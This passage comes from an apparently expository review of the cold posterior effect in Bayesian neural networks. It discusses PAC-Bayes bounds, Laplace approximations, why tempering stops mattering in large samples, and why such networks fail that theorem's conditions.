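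Pitas and Arbel computed Catoni's bound for classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and pictures of clothing. Both the bound and the test error fell as they cooled the posterior. The match is encouraging, although they note that such bounds are often loose. The bounds also concern the average loss of individual networks, whereas a Bayesian neural network averages the networks' predictions before the loss is computed. Such a bound does not account for disagreements that cancel out in the average, so it may favour colder posteriors than the averaged prediction needs.

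Their main experiments used the Laplace approximation, a Gaussian centred on a trained network. As T goes to zero, the Gaussian shrinks to that single network. They trained ten networks per dataset without augmentation, fitted a Gaussian around each, and averaged the predictions of 100 samples. The coldest posterior almost always had the best accuracy, so sampling around a trained network usually did not improve accuracy. No temperature was consistently best for cross-entropy. Some spread improved calibration, but it also lowered accuracy on every dataset except the clothing pictures. The results with augmentation were similar.

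Whether cooling helps can depend on the score. But the accuracy result reflects the approximation more than the Bayes posterior, because a Gaussian around one network can include many weight settings that predict badly. Averaging HMC samples at T = 1, without cooling, was more accurate than a single SGD network on CIFAR-10.

Pitas and Arbel also argue that changing the temperature does not simply correct a wrong prior or likelihood. For each dataset, they took ten networks with similar training and test accuracy and fitted a Gaussian approximation around each, keeping the prior fixed. At some temperatures, the test error differed widely among the ten approximations. They reason that a correction for misjudged label noise should not depend on which trained network is used.

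That is right, but an exact posterior would not depend on the starting network either. The variation therefore measures inference error. Inference error is therefore one of the causes, but this does not rule out that the model is also wrong. The experiment also compares test errors at fixed temperatures, so it does not show directly that the best temperature varies.

*How good is the Bayes posterior for prediction really?* also raises the possibility that architectures and tricks such as dropout don't suit a posterior average, because researchers designed and tuned them for single trained networks. If so, T near 0 does better on benchmarks partly because researchers selected the networks at that temperature. The architecture is formally part of the model, so this mismatch would still be a fault in the model, but changing the weight prior or the label noise might not fix it.

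### When the temperature stops mattering

The large-sample theorem of McLatchie and colleagues has two main conditions. First, a small change in the parameters must cause only a small change in the predictions. Second, the posterior must put nearly all its probability in a shrinking region around a single best parameter value, and the maximum-likelihood estimate must approach the same value. The posteriors at all temperatures in a fixed range then average over parameters that make almost the same predictions, so they predict almost equally well.

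On a large sample, tempering therefore cannot correct a wrong model, since every temperature leads to the same wrong prediction. In the example with a true noise variance of 2, raising T from 1 to 11 gains 0.153 nats per prediction with nine observations, 0.043 with 99 and 0.005 with 999. The best temperature keeps growing with n, so it eventually exceeds any fixed limit. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) proves a related result for a power α chosen from the data. The mean of the tempered posterior differs from an ordinary point estimate by an amount of order 1/(αn).

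Temperature can matter when the posterior has not concentrated, as in small samples. McLatchie and colleagues give the example of a coin that has shown only one side so far. At T = 0, the model gives the other side zero probability, so its loss is infinite when that side appears, and any higher temperature does better. In their simulations of such data, temperature still mattered for some datasets of 100 observations. In the linear regressions in *On Cold Posteriors of Probabilistic Neural Networks*, a clear cold posterior effect with five observations became much weaker with 50. Grünwald and van Ommen's warm posteriors are consistent with this, since their posterior kept moving to larger models instead of concentrating.

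Bayesian neural networks do not meet the theorem's conditions. One reason is that reordering the units of a hidden layer changes the weights but not the function, so there is no single best weight setting. This would be harmless on its own, because the predictions stay the same. More seriously, the functions also differ, as the swings in HMC's predictions for some CIFAR-10 test images show.

McLatchie and colleagues prove that temperature makes little difference in large samples. This does not show a gain from cooling, so it does not support their further suggestion that they have shown the cold posterior effect to be "a much more universal phenomenon". The theorem is more useful in reverse, because if temperature matters a great deal on a large dataset, the posterior has probably not concentrated, and the prior and the architecture still influence the predictions.

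Even with a correct prior, networks sampled from the posterior would disagree where the data don't constrain them, and cooling would on average make predictions worse. The case for a faulty model therefore depends on the gains being large and recurring across different tasks. Van der Vaart and colleagues found Q-learning gains that recur across several games without data augmentation, but their agents start with very little data.
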